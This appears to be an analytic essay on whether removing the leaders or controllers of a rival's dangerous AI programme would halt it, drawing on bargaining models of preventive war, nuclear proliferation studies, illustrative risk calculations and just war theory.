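# Removing the controllers of a dangerous AI programme in order to halt it

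## What removing a controller means and what it is supposed to stop

Governments have sometimes tried to stop a foreign weapons programme by removing the people who run it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam Hussein in the name of countering weapons of mass destruction, and the killing of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, has reopened the question of what such an act does to a nuclear programme. The same question could arise with artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a government believes that a rival country is months away from training an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, perhaps by helping people design a pathogen or because its makers would lose control of it. Protests and warnings have achieved nothing, and the government's advisers suggest removing the handful of people who keep the project going. The government has to judge whether removing them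 would be justified and whether it would stop the project.

No state is publicly known to have removed another's leaders to stop an AI programme, but researchers have started to study the wider danger of war over AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. Karl Mueller, writing in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks the most likely path from an AI race to war is an attack meant to halt or impede a rival's "real or imagined progress". The collection's editors mention assassination, along with sabotage and cyberattack, as a covert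 action a state might take. Mueller also points out that a state that has fallen behind may not want to attack at all. China's leaders, for example, might prefer to let American firms go first and then follow quickly.

Removing the people who run an unfinished AI project is almost always a preventive attack rather than a pre-emptive one. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as military action to keep an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, and a pre-emptive strike as an attack in response to an obvious threat of attack by that adversary. Before an unfinished project harms anyone, the training still has to succeed, the system has to be as capable as the attacker fears, and someone has to misuse it or lose control of it.

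A government might reply that waiting for an AI threat to become imminent is too dangerous. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that restraining the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing the model afterwards. If he is right, the best time to act is before any attack is imminent. This is an argument for prevention, but it doesn't make the forecast of catastrophe any more certain.

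### The terms

The *controlling actor* is the person, group or government whose orders determine whether a programme continues. Fame does not reliably identify this actor, because a little-known official who signs the budget may be able to stop the work when a celebrated chief scientist cannot.

*Removal* means ending a controlling actor's power by killing, capture, overthrow, occupation or legal order. Its purpose is a *halt*, meaning an end to work on the dangerous capability. Damage that sets the programme back a year is only a delay, however spectacular it looks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "halt" more broadly, for a worldwide moratorium on the most capable AI, possibly lasting decades. A government that fears one rival project may want only that project to end, but it faces some of the same difficulties on a smaller scale.

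After a removal, somebody else commands the programme's people, sites and materials. This *successor authority* could be a deputy, a military council, an occupying army, a court-appointed administrator, or several factions that each control a part. *Custody* is physical or technical possession of what the programme needs, such as uranium for a bomb, or chips or trained models for AI. Different parties may hold authority and custody. For example, a new president may have the legal right to shut down a project whose computers are in another country.

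Outsiders have *verifiable control* when they can check that the successor has stopped and can act if it has not. The checking is verification, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes as methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Verification does not include the ability to act, so if inspectors find a secret data centre and their governments do nothing, they have verified a violation but do not have control.

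### Other ways to stop a programme

Removal competes with three other approaches, and they differ mainly in who is giving the orders afterwards.

A state can wreck a programme's facilities and equipment with bombs or malicious software, but the leaders who wanted the programme remain in office. They can order it rebuilt, and may want it more than before.

Coercion also leaves the leaders in place, but tries to change their decision through threats. The threat might be sanctions, or sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence between AI powers. Coercion and removal undermine each other. In *If America Topples North Korea and Iran, What Happens Next?*, Perkovich (2017) argues that threats against authoritarian governments have pushed them to build nuclear weapons faster rather than stop. He notes that North Korean officials cite the fate of Muammar Qaddafi,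 the Libyan leader who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in the uprising of 2011. Perkovich adds that Qaddafi never had a significant nuclear capability, but his argument rests on the lesson that Pyongyang drew. Leaders who expect to be removed whatever they do have little reason to comply. His article is an opinion piece with a handful of cases, so it is better evidence that this effect exists than of how large it is.

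An inspected limit needs the consent of the leaders, who stay in place, accept a ceiling on what they may build and let outsiders inspect their work. Barnett describes a version for AI in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance.

These approaches can overlap. Barnett and Scher observe that a system of mutual sabotage threats would work only if each side could see the other's projects clearly, and that this might take so much coordination that the system would resemble an agreed limit. Removal can also end in an inspected limit, if the successor accepts one. It differs from the other approaches because it is a bet that a different person or government will decide differently.

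### Forms of removal

The forms vary a great deal in how much they leave standing.

| Form | Whose power it ends | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killing | One person's, or a small group's | The government or company, its staff, sites and materials, and usually a line of succession |
| Capture | The same | The same, plus a living leader whom followers may still regard as the rightful one |
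| Invasion with occupation | The whole government's | The staff and what they know, along with anything they hid or sent abroad |
| Support for a revolt | The government's, if the revolt succeeds | Sites and materials, now in the hands of people whom the outside supporter does not command |
| Legal order | A director's or owner's legal powers | The organisation, and everything beyond the court's reach |

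Political scientists who study foreign-imposed regime change, in which one state removes another's leader or government, draw a related distinction. According to a review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Alexander Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* sorts cases by whether the intervener removes only the leader, also builds new institutions, or restores an earlier regime. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise separates interventions that overthrow the leader from those that also change the political institutions around him. The distinction matters for a weapons programme because those institutions include the ministries, laboratories and security services that do the work, and a killing does not by itself change them.

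Legal orders get less attention, perhaps because a court has no power over a hostile foreign government. It may have power over a company on its own territory, even one with foreign owners. A recent Dutch case shows how such an order can work, though it did not involve AI development or weapons. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes basic chips that car manufacturers use in large numbers. In October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber, a commercial court in Amsterdam, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed Wingtech's shares in the company under a Dutch lawyer's management, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. On 11 February 2026 (Nexperia, 2026), the court kept both measures in force and ordered an investigation into the company's management, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at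 Nexperia*.

The court changed who ran the company without any violence. Meanwhile, Techzine reported that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary was producing 12-inch wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The judges had not set out to stop production. But if a government tried to shut down a programme by the same means, the order would work only where people obeyed the court.

### What an AI programme consists of

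Whether any of these methods could work depends on what is left when the controller has gone. An AI programme has five main parts.

*Compute*, the bulkiest part, means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, and a small number of factories make nearly all of the best chips.

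*Model weights* are the file of learned numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a few processors may be enough. Barnett puts the size of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. He concludes that it could be infeasible for a state to prove to others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

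*Staff* are the researchers and engineers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI work. His range runs from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer.

*Research knowledge* covers algorithms, methods for preparing data and experience of what fails. Much of it is in people's heads and some is in published papers. Not all of it requires a huge data centre to produce. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more computing power.

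All of this depends on *money*. A programme funded by private investors may lose its funding if they become afraid, while a state-funded programme may keep its budget until the government changes its mind.

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it by the time any international agreement takes effect. Anyone who copied a model file would then also get some of what the staff now contribute. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt. Readers who doubt the institute's forecasts of catastrophe may discount this expectation too, but the points about chips and file sizes don't depend on those forecasts.

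Control over the parts may lie with a state, a company, or both. Barnett and Scher write that chief executives or boards are in charge under light regulation. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes the alternative of development under government authority, on the model of the Manhattan Project. Mueller contrasts American technology firms with what he calls China's "more centrally controlled AI enterprise". Mixed arrangements are the hardest for outsiders to assess. If a company builds a system under a government contract, its board may be able to stop the work, but the government may be able to take over the project and restart it. Removing only one of these two controllers may therefore achieve nothing.

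### The chain from removal to halt

For removal to produce a halt that the removing government can rely on, four things have to be true.

1. The right actor is gone. The person or body removed really did have the power to continue or stop the work, and nobody who shared that power remains.
2. The programme depended on that actor. It ran because this leader or government wanted it, and would not simply carry on under its existing managers and budget.
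3. The successor chooses to stop. Somebody new now has the decision, and decides against the programme even though the rivalry or profits that started it may be unchanged.
4. Outsiders can tell. They can distinguish a successor that has stopped from one that says so.

The case for removing a controller to halt a programme fails if any one of these links fails, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for an AI programme, but they show how a plan that looks promising at every step can still be more likely to fail than succeed.

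The fourth link differs a little from the others, because a successor might really stop the dangerous work without being able to prove it. The government that carried out the removal would then still suspect its rival and wonder whether to strike, as it did before.

The form of removal affects which links are weak. Killing a leader requires little of the attacker but leaves the second and third links to chance. Occupation does much to secure them, because the occupier becomes the successor authority and can close the laboratories itself. But the occupier still has to find every part of the programme, and other countries have to trust it not to keep what it finds. One of the motives that Burdette and Demelash consider is the wish to secure AGI's advantages for oneself.

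Removing the controllers might delay the programme even if it fails to halt it, and a delay could be useful if an agreement with inspections were close. Delay is a more modest aim than a halt, and a government that justified removal on that basis would have to show that bombing or sabotage could not achieve the same delay without overthrowing anyone.

Most of the evidence on the four links comes from nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It should carry over best to questions about people, such as whether a successor keeps its predecessor's projects or whether institutions outlast the leader who built them. It carries over less well to custody and inspection, because uranium can't be copied and a nuclear programme has plants that outsiders can observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated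 that monitoring would have to intrude on a state's military and economic secrets. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that once weights or key algorithms have reached malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard.

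## Why a change of leader helps only if the successor can be held to a halt

A government that removes a reckless ruler hopes for a more reasonable successor, but even a reasonable successor may not stop the programme. Two states can have a reason to fight even when sensible people govern both, and replacing one of those people does not remove that reason.

The reason comes from an old puzzle about war. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals would usually both do better to agree on roughly the terms a war would bring, without fighting it. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that only two explanations for why they fail to do so hold up. Sometimes each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has good reasons to bluff. At other times there is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but one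 will later be able and tempted to break it, and no authority stands above states to hold it to its word.

A state that is growing stronger is in this position. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, because the promise might save it from attack while it is still weak, and its rival would like to accept. But both know that nothing will make the state keep its word once it is stronger. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise that it wouldn't push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. But nobody could have enforced that promise, and as Russia grew stronger, Austria would have given way and Russia would have kept pushing, whatever Russian leaders had originally wanted. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World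 War by itself.

In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, though it may not expect an invasion. That fits some fears about AI well, since a government might expect no attack from a rival with far better AI and still expect to lose every later negotiation. It fits the fear of an accident less well, because a system that escapes its makers' control gives nobody bargaining power. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to a race for artificial superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of the two.

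### The condition for preventive war

In a simple model of the argument, a rising state A and a declining state B bargain in every period over something worth 1, such as territory or influence. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in that period and every later one. A wins with probability p if the war comes now, and with a higher probability p′ if it comes in any later period. War reduces B's payoff by c in the period when it breaks out and in every period after that. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1, so a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

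1. If B attacks now, it wins the prize with probability 1 − p and pays c in each period. Attacking is worth (1 − p − c)/(1 − δ).
2. If B waits, A will be stronger from the next period on and will demand as much as B will put up with. B will put up with anything that is no worse than fighting at the new odds, so it ends up with 1 − p′ − c in each later period.
3. The most that A can do to buy B off today is to let B have the whole prize for the current period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(1 − p′ − c)/(1 − δ).
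4. B attacks if attacking is worth more than this. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and cancelling what they share leaves:

δp′ − p > (1 − δ)c

Fearon writes the cost as a lump sum, c_B, and gets the condition δp′ − p > c_B(1 − δ)². A cost of c in every period adds up to c/(1 − δ), and substituting this for c_B gives the condition above.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.01. If A's chance of winning will rise to p′ = 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33 and B attacks, because war now is worth 6 to B and waiting is worth 2.8 at best. If A's chance will rise only to 0.34, the left-hand side is 0.006 and B slightly prefers peace (6.04 against 6). B switches from peace to war when p′ exceeds about 0.344.

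Even a loss from war as large as a tenth of the prize in every period does little to deter B, because B can't escape it by waiting. A will know next year that B is reluctant to fight, and will demand more because of it. B therefore loses about as much in the future from its dislike of war as it would from the war itself, so only the difference in the current period affects its decision.

Powell (2006) derives a more general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which makes a useful check. In his version, peace fails if the declining state can secure more by fighting now than the rising state can credibly offer it. The rising state can credibly offer everything except what it could win by fighting later. If war also costs A an amount k in each period, his condition becomes δp′ − p > c + δk. With k = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.19, and neither example's result changes, because 0.33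 is above 0.19 and 0.006 is below it.

The two conditions give different results for moderate shifts, when p′ lies between about 0.344 and 0.544. Fearon assumes that the rising state sets the later terms and keeps everything that peace saves, whereas Powell's condition leaves those savings to the declining state. Whether a moderate shift leads to war therefore depends on which state has more power in the later bargaining, but a shift as large as the one from 0.3 to 0.7 leads to war under both conditions.

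Neither inequality includes anything about A's leader. Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly and that neither is especially greedy, yet B still attacks. If B replaced A's ruler with a wiser one and changed nothing else, p′ would stay the same, and B would have the same reason to attack.

A successor can help by changing p′. Fearon points out that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Halting a weapons programme has the same effect. In the example, A would have to keep its chance of winning below about 0.344, and B would have to be confident that it was. But an incumbent could also limit the programme this way.

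### What a victory leaves open

The derivation simplifies by assuming that each state acts as one person, that both know the odds, and that power shifts on schedule unless one of them fights. It also assumes that a war settles the matter for good, which is the most awkward assumption for anyone considering removal.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that if two states fight because one of them can't commit to restraint, it isn't clear how fighting would solve the problem unless it wiped one of them out. The loser can usually recover and become a rising state again. Killing a ruler does even less to solve the problem than winning a war, because it leaves the laboratories and staff in place.

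The example can be extended to include the risk that A's successor resumes the programme. (The extension is the author's own, not Fearon's or Powell's.) Suppose that A was heading for p′ = 0.7 and that B wins its war, but that with probability u the successor restores the programme and the old rivalry from the next period. B then gets the same 0.2 per period that it would have had by waiting. The war is worth 6 − 5.04u to B, which is better than waiting only if u is below about 0.63. If the successor is certain to resume, the war is worth only 0.96, about a third of the value of waiting. This is a harsh case, since a defeated programme rarely recovers in a single period, but the original model is at the opposite extreme, with u set at zero.

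Powell describes another motive for war that can make removal look attractive. If a state would otherwise have to spend money indefinitely to deter a rival, a single attempt to eliminate the threat, though expensive, may seem to cost less. Removal doesn't bring that saving if the successor needs watching too.

The removing government can have a commitment problem too. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more. A successor asked to give up a weapons programme has the same reason to fear further demands, and a stronger one because the foreign power asking has just removed its predecessor. That power therefore needs a way to commit itself to making no further demands, as well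 as a way to hold the successor to the halt.

Powell discusses a more hopeful result for this kind of bargain. In Fearon's 1996 model, the two sides never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War can come when one concession changes it abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. This is a reason to prefer a halt in stages to a single surrender, at least where a government can give up the programme one piece at a time.

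### Is it the leader or the situation?

Fearon deliberately leaves leaders out because he wants to know whether states would fight even if each behaved as a single rational actor. He acknowledges that domestic politics and irrationality may matter a great deal in practice. In some cases, the individual leader is hard to leave out. Powell notes that in 1939 the British became more willing to fight as they grew more confident about what Hitler wanted, because they concluded that they couldn't satisfy him.

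Statistical work on nuclear weapons also suggests that it matters who governs. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, compared personalist dictatorships with all other governments from 1946 to 2009. In a personalist dictatorship, one person dominates the state, and the party and army have little independent power. For most of the period, Way and Weeks measured this dominance with eight questions, such as whether access to high office depends on the leader's favour and whether the leader personally controls the security forces. They then used two existing lists of when weapons programmes began and ended to count the years in which each kind of government was pursuing a bomb.

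On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years, compared with 2.1 per cent for other governments. On the other list, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 per cent. The odds were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes, depending on the list, in statistical models that controlled for the number of neighbours, military resources and wealth, and excluded the smallest economies.

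Way and Weeks think that such rulers have stronger motives to build a bomb and fewer restraints. A dictator who fears a coup can't safely build a strong army, but he can get military power from scientists, who are less likely to overthrow him. A bomb also discourages foreigners from removing him. Few people at home can object to the expense.

One worry is that personalist regimes may simply be slow at building bombs, and so spend more years trying without success. Libya, for example, is recorded on one of the lists as pursuing the bomb from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore separately tested when programmes began. In one version of the test, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a programme in a given year. That result rests on only 15 or 17 programme starts, depending on the list, and is statistically weaker than the main finding.

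Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied whether leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion against a state were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their manuscript, *When Leaders Matter*, which was published as an article in 2015, used data on 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. They expected former rebels to prize national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and take more risks. The category is broad, including Mao Zedong and Saddam Hussein but also Charles de Gaulle and David Ben-Gurion.

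They estimated that a former rebel had nearly a 25 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 per cent for a leader without that background in otherwise identical circumstances. The first figure is 6.42 times the second. Both are higher than usual because they apply to leaders who have spent no time in office without a programme. The raw figures are lower, but the rate is still higher for former rebels. In the 1980s, former rebels pursued the bomb in 8.42 per cent of their yearly observations, and other leaders did so in 2.15 per cent of theirs.

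Dictators and ex-rebels do not come to power at random. Dangerous neighbourhoods may produce both rebels and bomb programmes, in which case leaders would explain less of the correlation than they seem to. Fuhrmann and Horowitz tried to account for this by controlling for civil war and for how leaders came to power, and by comparing leaders within the same country. The relationship held, although the within-country comparison cut their sample from 6,949 observations to 621 because it dropped every country that had never pursued the bomb.

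Their calculation for West Germany shows how the two influences combine. Helmut Schmidt, who became chancellor in 1974, had never been a rebel. Their model gives a country in West Germany's position a 28 per cent chance of pursuing the bomb under such a leader and a 76 per cent chance under a former rebel. The leader makes a big difference, but even 28 per cent is far above the model's 4 per cent for a non-rebel in more typical circumstances. Changing the chancellor would not have changed West Germany's position close to the Soviet bloc.

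Neither study measured what happens when outsiders replace a leader, and a government considering removal needs to know whether an existing programme would end. A leader's background could explain much about why programmes begin but far less about why they stop. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of the 41 leaders who pursued the bomb partly illustrates this. They came from 16 countries, 11 of which had more than one such leader. France had seven between 1954 and 1959. In Brazil the programme began under Ernesto Geisel, a former rebel, continued under two successors who had never been rebels, and ended in 1990 under a third.

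The other five countries are no better as evidence that a change of leader brings a halt. China and the Soviet Union built the bomb under the leaders who had pursued it. Muammar Qaddafi was still in power in Libya, and still pursuing the bomb, when the data end in 2000. South Korea's pursuit ended in 1975 while Park Chung-hee was still president. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the bomb was completed within months under Harry Truman. A leader who has stopped may also change her mind. The list shows India's pursuit stopping in 1966 and starting again in 1972, with Indira Gandhi in office both times.

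These were mostly ordinary successions, so we can't learn from them how a successor would behave under foreign pressure. A leader installed by foreigners also has divided loyalties. But these cases suggest that a programme can outlast the person who first wanted it, especially when the rivalry behind it continues.

The studies also have different implications for how to remove a leader. If the danger comes from one person's history, as Fuhrmann and Horowitz's results suggest, killing or capturing that person might reduce it. But if it comes from a system that concentrates power in one person, a successor may be just as dangerous. Kim Il-Sung and his son, who succeeded him as leader of North Korea, are both on the list.

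Removing a personalist ruler could even make a programme more competent. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from Stanford's CISAC, describes how Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state and Qaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions to keep power for themselves. This damaged both countries' capacity to build a bomb. A successor who restored orderly government might want a bomb less but be better able to build one.

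Domestic politics can also create a commitment problem. Powell describes a country with two factions, one of them in office. The ruling faction may choose to fight if winning a war would help it stay in power, even though a settlement would leave the country richer, because the other faction can't credibly promise to share the gains after taking over. Removing the ruling faction puts its successor in the same position. A new government with a weak hold on office might find that a weapons programme, or defying foreign inspectors, also helps it stay in power.

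### Secrecy, and the price of ending it

So far B has known exactly how fast A was rising, but governments that worry about a weapons programme seldom know this. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the conflict research blog Political Violence at a Glance, introduces *Known Unknowns* (2014) by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. The paper argues that most large and rapid shifts of power come from decisions to arm, and that slow economic growth is a less common source.

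This changes the problem, because one state can try to deter another from deciding to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's model, if B could see A's decision perfectly, B could threaten to attack as soon as A started work, so A would not start and the two would stay at peace. But if A might get away with arming in secret, it is tempted to try. B knows this and may attack without firm evidence, and it may well attack a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro find that this mistake becomes more likely as preventive war becomes more effective, because a state needs less proof to attack when the attack is more likely to work. They give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example.

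A removal doesn't clear up the uncertainty. The government that carried it out knew, or thought it knew, something about the old leadership's plans, but it may know much less about the new leadership, and its informants may have died or fled.

Inspection is the obvious remedy, but states often refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why a state might refuse even if it has nothing to hide and would like to spend less on arms. Inspections close enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy where the state's forces are and how to destroy them. If inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side would leave the other too exposed, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, however much both would gain from it.

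Fearon describes a similar trap before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it struck at once. If the Russians had known how strong Japan was, they might have offered better terms. But the Japanese couldn't prove their strength without revealing how they meant to use it, which would have spoiled the plan.

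A successor government has more reason than most to fear exposure, because the states that want to inspect it have shown that they will attack. A complete list of its sites and senior staff would make another attack easier. The problem is worse for AI if Vaynman and Volpe are right about how intrusive the monitoring would have to be. An inventory of data centres that helps inspectors would also help anyone planning to bomb those sites, so the successor would worry about handing it over.

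That leaves two ways of making inspection acceptable to the inspected state, and killing its previous leader doesn't help with either. The inspectors could use a method that confirms the halt and reveals little else, if one exists. Or the state could have less reason to fear what others might do with the information, perhaps because it has a strong ally or because the inspectors come from countries it trusts.

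### An illustrative calculation

A simple model of expected harm helps show what removal adds. The model is the author's own, and its numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. Unlike the bargaining models, it covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

Let r0 be the chance that the programme causes a catastrophe if the incumbent stays in power and nobody inspects it. After a removal, the successor stops of its own accord with probability s. If it carries on, the chance of a catastrophe is r1 unless outsiders intervene. They detect the continued work with probability d, and detection leads to a stop with probability e, so they end the programme with probability de. The risk that remains after a removal is therefore (1 − s)(1 − de)r1. If H is the harm that the catastrophe would do and C is the harm done by the removal itself, including deaths and any wider war, removal does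 more good than harm only if:

[r0 − (1 − s)(1 − de)r1]H > C

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.20 if the incumbent stays (r0) and 0.30 if a successor continues the programme (r1). The successor's programme is riskier because frightened people may hurry, hide the work in poorly supervised places or lose track of who is in charge. If the successor has a 30 per cent chance of stopping, then without verification the risk after removal is 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, so killing or overthrowing the incumbent has made catastrophe slightly more likely.

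If outsiders have a 75 per cent chance of detecting continued work and an 80 per cent chance of stopping what they detect, then de = 0.6 and the risk falls to 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.084. But if the incumbent had accepted the same verification, the risk would have been 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, and C would not have arisen.

The result depends heavily on the successor, so we repeat the calculation for a more promising one, who has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the programme.

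| | Successor has a 30% chance of stopping | Successor has a 50% chance of stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent stays, no verification | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Removal, no verification | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Removal, with verification | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Incumbent stays and accepts verification | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With the more promising successor, removal lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.15 even if nobody can check. With these values of r0 and r1, an unverified removal reduces the risk whenever s is above one third. But the attacker has to know that s is above one third for a successor who may not yet have been chosen, and cannot correct the mistake if the guess is wrong.

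The value of r1 matters just as much. If the successor's programme were no riskier than the incumbent's, a 30 per cent chance of stopping would reduce the unverified risk to 0.14. Someone who expects removal to leave the programme demoralised and short of money, and therefore less dangerous, could reasonably set r1 lower still.

Verification lowers the risk under either leader, so it shrinks the advantage of changing leaders. A successor with a 50 per cent chance of stopping is worth 0.05 if verification is impossible, but only 0.02 if both leaders would accept verification with de = 0.6. In the second case, removal is worthwhile only if C is less than 2 per cent of H.

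The case for removal is therefore strongest when the incumbent refuses all inspection and the successor would accept it. Removal then cuts the risk from 0.20 to 0.084, even if the successor has only a 30 per cent chance of stopping voluntarily, and would be worth a C of up to 11.6 per cent of H. But the successor might also refuse inspection, because Coe and Vaynman's problem still applies and a government that has just come to power through foreign violence has reasons to refuse that its predecessor lacked. The attacker must also have established that the incumbent's refusal was final. If a guarantee against attack would have changed the incumbent's mind, removal is better compared with the bottom row of the table.

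The model gives equal weight to detection, d, and enforcement, e. Suppose that inspectors catch 95 per cent of violations but their governments stop only one in five of those. Then de is 0.19, and the risk after removal with the less promising successor is 0.17, about twice the risk under the stronger arrangement. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could lead a nervous inspecting power to punish a successor who had complied. Debs and Monteiro's work suggests this problem could be serious.

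People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction may have some reason to give C little weight, because H is so much larger, but only when the expression in square brackets is clearly positive. H multiplies that expression even when it is negative. For the unverified removal with a 30 per cent chance of stopping, it is −0.01, so the larger the catastrophe, the more harm the removal does.

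## When removal is morally justified

The expected-harm model adds up deaths without regard to who dies, but most people think it matters who dies. Killing a general who has ordered a massacre is different from killing his driver, even if either death would delay the massacre by a day. Just war theory deals with such differences. It grew mainly out of Catholic moral theology, and philosophers, lawyers and soldiers still argue in its terms.

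Just war theory sets several tests for a state that wants to use force. The state needs a just cause, such as defence against aggression, and a reasonable chance of success. Force must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would work, and the harm must be proportionate to the good the state can expect to achieve. A legitimate authority must make the decision. A separate rule, discrimination, forbids deliberate attacks on people who are not legitimate targets.

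### Just cause before anyone has attacked

A government that removes the controllers of an unfinished programme acts before anyone has attacked it, so it has difficulty meeting the first test. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), rejects preventive war but allows first strikes against a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. When these are absent, he argues, a state that strikes first makes war on soldiers who have threatened nobody and are doing nothing wrong.

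Walzer's main example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. He doubts that Egypt meant to start a war. But it had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Egypt could keep its regular soldiers on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who couldn't stay in uniform for long. Waiting was therefore dangerous in itself, and Walzer judges the Israeli strike legitimate.

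Few AI programmes would meet Walzer's conditions. He doesn't count the military preparations of an ordinary arms race as a threat unless they break a limit that the parties have formally or tacitly agreed, and the leading AI powers have agreed no limit on training. If they agreed one and a government secretly broke it, the breach could count towards a just cause. A laboratory that might lose control of its system doesn't meet even the first condition, because its directors don't intend to injure anyone.

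David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), reaches a slightly more permissive view for different reasons. He judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. A general permission to strike whenever fighting now is better than fighting later does badly by that standard, even if every government is honest. It would allow a great many wars and rest on predictions that reasonable people dispute and that people make badly when they are afraid. It would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other, since each would have reason to fear the other's preventive attack.

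Luban makes an exception for "rogue states", which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to threaten others. When such a state arms itself, an attack may be close to certain even if nobody knows when it will come. He therefore suggests measuring imminence by probability instead of time, and gives 80 per cent as an example threshold. Only the likely victim may act, so if Saddam Hussein had been building nuclear weapons, Iran or Israel might have had a case for war, but the United States and Britain would not have.

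Luban also warns against relying on cumulative probability. An enemy with a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any one year has roughly an 80 per cent chance of attacking at some point in the next 15 years (1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79). But a yearly chance as low as 10 per cent suggests that the enemy has no present intention of attacking, and that the danger comes from accidents or changes of mind. Luban wants evidence about the state's history, policy and likely intentions. In his view, it would not have been enough to say that Saddam's successors, whoever they were, might one day give terrible weapons to terrorists. By the same reasoning, a government does not have sufficient grounds to remove the controllers of a rival's AI project if its real worry is that somebody worse may inherit the project.

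The rule that only the victim may act does little to limit force against AI, because if the feared catastrophe is global, every state can claim to be a likely victim. Luban limits force more by excluding threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's deliberate acts. He points out that if only the likelihood and severity of harm counted, a state that emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target. An accidental AI catastrophe resembles pollution more than a planned invasion, so his doctrine doesn't permit force to prevent it. Someone could reasonably call this arbitrary, since the victims of an accident are just as dead, and Luban takes that objection seriously. He keeps his doctrine narrow because a wider one would permit too many wars. Because this reason depends on consequences, it weakens as the feared accident gets worse.

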